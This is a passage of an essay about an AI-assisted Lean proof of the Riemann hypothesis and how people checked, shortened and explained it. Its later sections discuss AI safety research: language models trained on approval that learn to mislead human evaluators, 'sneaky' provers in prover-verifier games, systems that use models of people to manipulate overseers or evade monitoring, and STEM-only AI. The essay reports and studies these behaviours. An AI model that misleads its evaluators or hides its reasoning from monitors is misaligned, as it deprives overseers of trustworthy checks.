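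Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. If the real part is 1/2, the wave grows roughly like √x. A zero with real part 3/4 would add a wave that grows like x^(3/4). When x is a trillion, the first kind of error is around a million and the second would be around a billion.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

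Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files that prove the Riemann hypothesis and four further theorems. One of the four is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes with a given remainder, such as the primes ending in 7.

People only had to read two lines to find out what the code proves. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces this formal statement, which was already in Mathlib. The statement is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

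Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files on the day of the release and confirmed that the five theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran independent kernels on an exported copy of the proof, about 62 gigabytes in size. One kernel, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, whose checking rules have their own formal proof, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't process the file because it didn't support one of the definitions, but a newer version could.

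Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a similar check on his university's servers and had the results the next day. Both mathematicians used Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This overlap matters little because the kernels determine whether the proof is correct, and both men published what others need to repeat the checks.

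The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. By the time they declared "full confidence" in the proof, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. All four of Kevin Buzzard's questions about AI-generated Lean proofs had good answers within about a day. None of those questions was about why the theorem is true, and Buzzard told a reporter soon afterwards that nobody yet knew why.

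### Why there was no paper

Claude had also written the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge said this version was more than 250,000 pages long, called it a massive, unreadable travesty of slop, and decided it would be "obviously inappropriate" to publish it. He found that the proof of the first theorem began by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2.

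Three days after the release, Alpöge admitted that the length was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the text is really about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge explained that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had tried to make it as long as possible, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary. The page count is therefore a poor guide to the argument's difficulty. Still, reading the shorter version at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

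An author can normally explain a proof even if the paper is badly written. Alpöge could explain this one only in part. He knew that the argument had started from a simpler, already solved version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's solution counts points by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. If it is zero five times over at each point, as (x − 3)⁵ is at x = 3, there can be at most 20 points.

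Stepanov's method uses derivatives to construct repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, so a sum over primes up to a million would use about a thousand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, who expects this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

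He had guided Claude to the right setting, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the theory behind the later steps and was presenting a complete argument before learning the mathematics around it. He promised to study it and write it up properly.

### Shortening the code

Volunteers soon set up a project to map the proof and shorten it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the files contained comments and that the final argument made up just 6.6 percent of the code. The rest built the tools the argument used, including large areas of established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

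That should help a specialist, who doesn't need a familiar theory written out from the beginning, but 6.6 percent of 17.4 million lines is still more than a million.

The volunteers first tried automatically deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. This removed at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows one likely reason: every file except the last is imported by at least one other, so no whole files were left unused. A file can be imported without anything in it being necessary, but a program that only deletes code can't replace a long argument with a shorter one.

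On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a far shorter proof of the same five theorems. He, some colleagues and Claude had spent several days rewriting and reorganizing the original. They produced two editions:

| Edition | Lines of code | Total lines, with comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | n/a | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
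| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the compact edition in one or two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Rubinstein checked the compact edition too. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's, and six kernels accepted the proof.

So most of the original's length came from how Claude first wrote it. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

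The two new editions also suggest that a shorter proof is not always easier to follow. Working from the same argument, the same team used about four times as much code in the edition meant for readers as in the other, and added a guide to navigating it.

Jay estimates from the ratio of code to text in the original that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes the joke figure of 250,000 pages, and assuming 60,000 instead gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the compact edition may fit more of the argument into each line.

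### What people can follow so far

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who had also been recording who checked what, made an illustrated atlas of the original proof. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three stages.

The first concerns certain sums over the primes, with their expected values subtracted. If the hypothesis is true, what remains can't grow much faster than √x. The proof shows that a combination of these sums stays below roughly that size throughout certain long intervals, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2). An interval starting at 10,000 would end at a million, and there are such intervals for arbitrarily large Y.

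The second stage shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 is incompatible with this limit. The third uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. Zeros away from the line come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Since there are no zeros to the right of 1/2, there can't be any between 0 and 1/2 either.

A number theorist would recognize the second and third stages as well-understood techniques. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which uses the chains of theta lifts along with several other advanced theories. She could therefore know the outline without understanding why the limit holds.

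Rubinstein's guide has the same gap. He wrote it with Claude, Gemini and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and aimed for the style of classical analytic number theory. The first version, dated the day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, dated a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright.

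The thirteen hypotheses show where the explanation is unfinished. They cast no doubt on the theorem, since Lean has checked a complete proof. But someone still has to write a readable proof of each hypothesis and make sure it matches what the Lean code establishes. Otherwise the guide could explain a slightly different argument, as happened with OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations.

The guide also works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. Both should help a reader decide where to begin. A specialist in one of those results could start with the part of the argument that depends on it.

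Shorter accounts followed. According to McBurnett, by November 30 Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude under his direction, that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. The next day the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the main lecture theatre to hear it.

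Thorne, who was not an author of the proof, gave his talk eleven days after the release, when the written guides still had gaps. The proof could therefore pass Tao's test, which is whether someone can give an expert-level talk on it, even though much of the detail is still only in Lean.

### Who did the explaining, and with what

People directed all of this work but relied on tools for most of it. The table lists the tools and whether each contained information about human readers.

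| Work | Who directed it | Tools | Information about readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof | Sutherland, Rubinstein and many others | Kernels, often run through Claude Code | None in the kernels |
| Deleting unused code | Volunteers | Automatic deletion | None needed |
| Two shorter Lean proofs | Sernau and colleagues | Claude | Learned from human writing |
| 265-page guide | Rubinstein | Claude, Codex and Gemini | Learned from human writing |
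| 73-page account | Adriazola | Claude | Learned from human writing |

The tools that had no information about readers were excellent for checking the proof but nearly useless for shortening it. All the work that made the proof easier to read involved language models. These models have at least the second grade in the earlier table of reader models, a style learned from human texts. They also have some of the third, because their developers train them on people's judgments of their answers.

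Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an interactive website, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), at the request of the biologist Casey Dunn. It starts with a sum readers could do by hand and lets them watch what happens as s falls towards 1, where the total stops being finite. Claude then tells them to remember that boundary because it matters for everything that follows. A system that writes such a sentence has some information about where beginners get confused, whether or not anyone gave it a list of those places.

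Thorne, by contrast, was speaking to mathematicians, and he shares much of their training, whatever he used to prepare. The people who directed the written guides had the same advantage. Rubinstein chose the style of classical analytic number theory because he knows people who read it, so knowledge of what readers would understand came partly from him and partly from the three AI systems.

This makes the Riemann proof weak evidence that a prover can ignore readers and leave the explaining to people. The explainers used AI systems that had learned about readers. The prover itself was Claude, which could presumably have written comments in more than one file, but the kernel accepted the code without them and Alpöge wanted the shortest way to a certain answer. Claude's knowledge of readers didn't make the first proof readable, but it was available later, when people asked for a documented edition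 and the same family of models helped write it.

The proof was also easier to explain because the prover had been trained on human mathematics. It uses theta lifts, Galois representations and other concepts that mathematicians invented and named, so specialists can recognize its parts. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. A system of the sort Sarnak proposed, which starts without any human theory, might produce a proof with no parts that specialists recognize. Two weeks of progress on this proof are little evidence of how long that one would take to explain.

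### Two results that experts absorbed sooner

In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can solve certain problems. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

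The theorem implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits can't read exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer would need.

Computer scientists already knew how this would follow from the conjecture. The probability that a quantum computer outputs yes is a polynomial in the input bits, and its degree is at most twice the number of reads. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial stays between 0 and 1 but varies noticeably, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the rest hardly affect the answer.

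The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a Lean certificate, as the Riemann proof does. But Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, also reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. These experts were well prepared because they had known for years what the conjecture was for and could fit a proof into an existing argument as soon as they had one.

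The other result is about minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns with cable and knows the cost of every possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that finds this tree without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network.

On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with such an algorithm. Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with very little intellectual help from people. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The authors described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

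They did this before they published, so other people first saw a paper that three specialists had already worked through and rewritten. Alpöge published the Riemann proof before explaining most of it. He was open about this and felt he could not wait any longer. The proof's backlog of unexplained mathematics therefore exists partly because of when he chose to publish. If he had kept the proof private until he could explain it, he would have spared other people the confusion, but they could not have helped him, and the shortened version might have taken much longer.

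### When people can keep up

Both of the quicker results are in theoretical computer science, which probably helped, because the people who received each proof could be expected to know the surrounding theory. Any one reader would need to know much more to understand the Riemann proof. According to Torres's summary of comments made to Quanta Magazine, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

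Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this breadth with Claude's help. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and compared five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the other proofs. When one step used another, the two came from different fields 29 percent of the time, also the highest share. His program sorted the files largely by their names, and Zador cautions that he is not a mathematician. But his result agrees with Nuccio's impression. It suggests that an expert in theta lifts may be unable to explain the parts about Galois representations, so several people would have to learn from one another before anyone could explain the whole proof.

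Three cases can't show how much of the delay comes from breadth, because the proofs also differ in length, in the author's command of the subject, and in whether a written version existed at the start. The Riemann proof is also only two weeks old. On the day it was released, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he expected distilling its ideas to take years. The code shrank to less than a hundredth of its length within five days, but nobody has yet written a readable proof of the main inequality, so he may still be right.

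People can also check a proof quickly without understanding it quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found using AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the claimed proof depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

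People and machines quickly established that Masullo's readable draft didn't work and that Alpöge's unreadable code did. Explaining a correct proof takes longer, partly because no similar test shows when the explanation is finished.

Mathematicians used to have a rough test of whether people understood a proof, which was whether others could use its ideas on new problems. That test may no longer work, because if a machine can apply a method to a new problem, a successful extension no longer shows that a person has understood it. Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to whole families of related number systems, with a result that so far depends on three published theorems. McBurnett counts this among several efforts in which AI did much of the searching, drafting and formalizing.

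The Riemann hypothesis also received far more attention than most theorems will. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the proof, volunteers mapped it, and hundreds of people attended a lecture. OpenAI's release in October contained 377 results, most from a single prompt, according to the coverage that Torres summarizes. If one expert needed two weeks to digest each result, the batch would take more than 14 years. Mathematics has enough people to do that once, if they want to, but a company can produce another batch long before they finish.

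People can plausibly recover the ideas behind a proof afterwards when it settles a single famous theorem or a question whose specialists are waiting for the result. They are likely to fall behind on the many results that nobody was waiting for. AI systems could write guides to those as well, but Rubinstein and Adriazola each supervised only one proof closely. With hundreds of results, there may be no number theorist to point out that a guide has skipped the only difficult step.

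## Whether writing for readers gives a system risky knowledge of people

The AI systems that helped people explain the Riemann proof had learned a good deal about readers. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of such knowledge, and two of them matter for mathematics. Human judgement is a weaker check on a system that has learned what people approve of, and a good model of people could easily be used to manipulate them.

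### When a good impression stops being evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant compare checking to an exam. A student's mark reflects what she knows if she studies the subject, but it increasingly reflects how good she is at exams if she studies past papers instead. A system that has learned what readers like is similar to a student who has studied past papers.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a system writes 1,000 explanations, of which 500 are faithful, meaning they correctly describe how the proof works. To a mathematician reading quickly, 90 percent of the faithful explanations and 20 percent of the unfaithful ones look good. That makes 450 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations that look good, so the probability that a good-looking explanation is faithful is 450/550, or about 0.82.

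Now suppose that training the system on readers' approval makes 80 percent of its unfaithful explanations look good. There are then 400 unfaithful explanations that look good alongside the 450 faithful ones, so the probability that a good-looking explanation is faithful falls to 450/850, or about 0.53. The mathematician learns almost nothing from her good impression, since half of all the explanations were faithful anyway.

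The developers would hope the training also made more of the explanations faithful, but the faithful share would have to rise from 50 to 80 percent just to bring the probability back to 0.82.

Researchers have measured a similar effect outside mathematics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. They then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent in two versions of the reading task, and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent in the programming task.

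These shifts are smaller than the invented one. If half of the answers were right and people accepted 90 percent of the right ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right would fall from 0.69 to 0.58 when the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often. They too had learned from human writing, so the reward for approval seems to have caused most of the misleading behavior. A prover that learns only from whether a kernel accepts its proofs gets the safer kind of reward.

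### Explaining and manipulating

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system with a good psychological model of people could use it to hide its activities, get around security or manipulate the people in charge. The model would help it predict the mistakes they might make and the loopholes they might overlook. Even a modest model of readers can show an author where they are likely to lose track of an argument, and the author can use that knowledge to add an explanation there or to hide a gap there.

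In February 2021, Garrabrant discussed these risks with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. By then, his main reason for avoiding human models had become that they make a system harder to oversee. If developers can see roughly what a system is reasoning about, and it should be thinking only about number theory, any reasoning about people is a warning sign. But if its job includes predicting what will confuse a reader, they expect it to reason about people and have to distinguish helpful predictions from manipulative ones. Garrabrant thought researchers might be able to detect reasoning about people within 20 years, but he saw no hope of their being able to tell the helpful kind from the manipulative kind.

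Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to spot in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He also pointed to a drawback of avoiding human models. When people give a system feedback on its reasoning, and not only on its results, the feedback carries a lot of information about them, and the system will pick some of it up. Developers who want to keep a system from learning about people therefore have to give up much of their oversight of its reasoning, and it may end up reasoning in ways that nobody would have approved.

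How much this feedback adds depends on the task. Shah guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that it might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only about 1 percent to a sales or marketing system, which would contain a great deal of it anyway. On this view, a system's purpose matters more than who trains it. A prover would start with little information about people, much less than an explainer would.

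Shah's objection is less serious for theorem proving than elsewhere. A kernel checks every step of the finished proof, so mathematicians can rely on the proof even if they know nothing about the search that found it. But the kernel doesn't check what else the system was reasoning about or what it was trying to achieve. That matters more if the system can also run programs or use the internet.

Shah also considered a system without human models less risky if it were only somewhat more capable than people, but much more frightening if vastly more capable. If such a system had goals of its own, it might want resources from the outside world, and it could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely forever on keeping human models out of systems.

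### A machine for science only

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a system of this kind in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a model is computing, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything outside those fields. Hubinger thought it would be much less able to trick people and could still help cure major diseases.

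He also listed serious weaknesses. A STEM AI might build other models that did think about the outside world. It also couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making it safer.

A STEM AI could find proofs, but explaining them to mathematicians would mostly fall outside its permitted subjects. Its developers could perhaps give it a list of theorems that readers know, since such a list is mathematics. They would find it much harder to let it predict which step will surprise a reader, because the transparency tools are meant to catch reasoning about people.

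Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that it isn't obvious how to put a system without knowledge of people to good use, even if it could prove any theorem. Mathematicians partly avoid this difficulty because they already state many of their goals as theorems, but they face it again when they want to understand the proofs. The proposal also assumes that a system can become very capable in science without learning from people. If Sarnak is right about deep theorems, though, a prover would need human mathematics to get far.

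### What a reader model can't change

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a way to check a system's work that did not depend on what the system had learned about people. Formal mathematics has one, because even a system that understood every mathematician perfectly could not get a false proof past a correctly working Lean kernel. The system could look for a bug in the kernel, but knowing about people would hardly help with that.

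The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but a persuasive system could still convince people that this statement means more than it does. The best defence is for a trusted person to write the formal statement before the system starts, as Lean's comparison tool allows. The kernel also doesn't check whether a result matters. A system that had learned from readers' enthusiasm might present a routine theorem as a breakthrough, and no program could settle a disagreement about the theorem's importance.

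The kernel also leaves open whether the explanation matches the proof. Bastounis and colleagues give an example about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when rows and columns trade places. If you multiply such a matrix A by itself, the numbers on the diagonal of the result never have a negative sum. For example:

```
A  =   1   2          A × A  =    5   −4
       2  −3                     −4   13
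```

The diagonal adds up to 5 + 13 = 18, which is also the sum of the squares of the entries of A: 1 + 4 + 4 + 9.

Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a written proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero. The chatbot's Lean proof skipped this step and added up the squares of the original entries, as in the example. Both proofs are correct, but the Lean check does not verify the step the chatbot left out.

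Explaining a formal proof carries the same danger. An explainer could describe an argument that readers find natural but that the Lean proof doesn't use. The theorem would still be true, so this does less harm than a false theorem. But a mathematician who tries the described idea on another problem could waste months on a method that never worked.

A program can check some explanations piece by piece. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) introduces a system for geometry that splits a written proof into segments and formalizes them separately, so that each written step has a matching formal one. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes how to use Lean to test individual claims in a written proof. A passing test is strong evidence only if the Lean statement means the same as the written claim. Someone still has to compare the two, but two short statements are much easier to compare than two whole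 proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Their claim is about all possible texts, so a program could still handle most ordinary explanations well. An explainer could also make the job easier by writing in short, unambiguous steps, though the result might be tedious to read.

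### Practising on a weaker reader

Developers could rely less on human approval by having a weaker AI model stand in for the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school arithmetic problems. A large language model, the prover, learned to write solutions that a much smaller one, the verifier, could check.

Their training ran in rounds. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to mislead it.

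OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Shawna's father is five times her age. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. One sneaky solution multiplies 3 by 5 instead of 3 by 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. It is laid out as tidily as a correct solution, and every step after the error follows from it.

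The researchers gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. They also tested a prover that they had trained only to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging solutions from before the training. But after training with the game, the helpful prover wrote solutions that people judged about as accurately as the original model's.

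Training with the prover-verifier game raised the prover's accuracy about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent with the game and 80 percent with correctness alone.

The game is a promising way to get clear writing without collecting human ratings. The verifier had learned from human mathematics, but the training didn't reward the prover for pleasing people. The verifier has to be the right size, though. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

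The same training also teaches a system to mislead. People seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. A single network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending only on its instructions. A wrong instruction could therefore reverse the system's goal, which Kumar and Garrabrant had worried a bug might do.

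The game also doesn't apply directly to proofs. For an arithmetic problem, developers can compare the final answer with the known one during training. An explanation of a proved theorem always ends with a true statement, however badly it describes the proof, so the ending can't be used to distinguish the helpful role from the sneaky one. Developers would need to label individual steps as right or wrong. Lean could provide some labels, but only for steps that someone had translated faithfully.

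Human checkers also vary more than a fixed program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may fail to answer a reasonable question well. The 45-second tests measured whether people could spot errors in arithmetic, not whether they understood why a solution worked. A research mathematician has to do both, which usually takes weeks.

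### Explanations that read too well

Training a system too hard on readers' approval can make its explanations worse even if every sentence is true. Tao warns that an AI system that fixes a proof's typos and awkward phrases may also remove the signs of the author's struggle, which show readers where to be careful. The hard steps then look as easy as the routine ones.

In the example with the 1,000 explanations, polish would make faithful and unfaithful ones look alike. Tao argues that polish can also do harm when all of them are faithful. A student who easily reads a polished proof may think she understands it until she tries to adapt it. Her approval would be sincere, so training a system on it would not discourage the system from writing such proofs.

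Tao suggests that authors help others digest a result by describing their insights and false starts, and he notes that current AI tools reveal little about how they solved a problem. A prover could supply some of this information without a model of its readers, for instance by recording which lemmas took the most attempts. That record would accurately show where the machine had trouble. But a geometer may find a step obvious even if it took the machine thousands of attempts, and may spend a day on a page of algebra that the machine finished instantly.

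### Separating the prover from the explainer

Developers could use different systems to find proofs and explain them. A prover with as little information about people as possible would find the proof, a kernel would check it, and an explainer with a model of the reader would write it up. Kirchner and colleagues suggested something similar, because training a model to write clearly while it solves problems may limit how well it solves them.

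Kim and Lee built a small version for school arithmetic. They first trained a solver only to get the right answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the answers the same. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and 56.9 percent were still right after translation, so there was almost no legibility tax. A single model that they trained with a version of the older game got only 22.3 percent right. Kim and Lee think this may be partly because that model had no room to reason before writing its solution.

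They didn't test whether people found the translations clearer. They also call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Every explanation of a proved theorem would count as faithful by that standard, even one that described an entirely different argument.

A more demanding method links each sentence to a step in the proof. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model each Lean tactic and the state of the proof before and after it. The model writes a sentence about that step, and the system then summarizes the sentences by following the proof's structure. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up the tactic it describes. The summary is harder to check because the model has to choose what to leave out.

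Separating the prover from the explainer has several advantages. The explainer can't change the theorem or the proof, so its mistakes affect only people's understanding. Several organisations can write their own explainers for the same proof, and readers can compare them. The prover receives no information about which explanations people liked. It would also have no need to reason about people, so its developers could monitor it for any such reasoning, as Garrabrant wanted.

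The main difficulty with using separate systems to find and explain proofs is that the explainer has to understand the proof. For a theorem like the Riemann hypothesis, that may take a system about as capable as the one that found it. The explainer would then have the most worrying combination, great capability and a good model of people. In the Riemann case, Claude helped both to find the proof and to explain it, so that case is not evidence of how well separating the two roles would work.

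### When people choose the prover

Readers would still have some influence even with a strict separation. Suppose eight companies offer human-free provers, and mathematicians buy the one whose proofs are easiest to explain. The others go out of business or copy it. Readers' preferences have then determined which design survives, even though no prover has learned from a reader.

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that people who reject a system whose work looks bad and try another version favour versions whose work looks good, whether or not it is. But they think this pressure is weaker than training directly on approval, because it acts much less often.

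Choosing one of eight provers supplies at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, because each answer can halve the number of provers that remain. If people made such a choice every month for ten years, they would supply the equivalent of at most 360 answers, while training on a million yes-or-no ratings could supply up to a million. These limits don't measure how much a system would learn about people, but they suggest that occasional choices give it much less room to fit readers' weaknesses.

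The kernel limits the pressure further, because every prover that people choose between has to produce correct proofs. People's preferences therefore can't favour a false theorem that looks true, but they could still favour proofs that seem clearer than they are. The distinction between choosing and training would disappear if a company automatically collected its customers' preferences and trained the next prover on them.

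### Which reader models carry which risks

The four grades of reader model differ greatly in how much they could weaken human judgement or help a system manipulate people. The table gives a plausible ranking. Only the effect of training on approval has direct experimental support here, and the experiments used tasks outside research mathematics.

| Reader model | Human judgement as a check | Possible use in manipulation |
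|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known results | Nearly as strong as before | Very little |
| Style learned from human texts | Weaker, because mistakes can appear in fluent, conventional prose | Little from mathematics papers, much more from general writing |
| Feedback from test readers | Much weaker if the reward is approval | Some, since the system learns what works on a group |
| Model of one reader | Weakest for that reader, though others can still check | Greatest, since the system knows her particular gaps and reactions |

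A fixed list still carries some risk, because a system could use it to hide a false claim behind a theorem the reader has never studied. But the system would need a reason to do so, and a reward based on whether the kernel accepts the proof doesn't provide one.

The style a system learns from human texts depends on the texts. A model trained only on mathematics papers would learn how authors introduce a lemma and perhaps which steps they tend to skip. A general language model is also trained on novels, advertisements and arguments between strangers, and could learn far more about how to influence people. Most current systems that write good explanations are general models, so their risk comes mainly from knowledge they didn't need for mathematics.

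Instead of rewarding the explainer for test readers' approval, developers could use a better reward and check whether those readers can answer a new question about the theorem. The explainer might still learn to prepare people for the questions it expects, which is Kumar and Garrabrant's exam problem again. To guard against this, developers could keep some readers and questions out of training and use them only to test the finished system.
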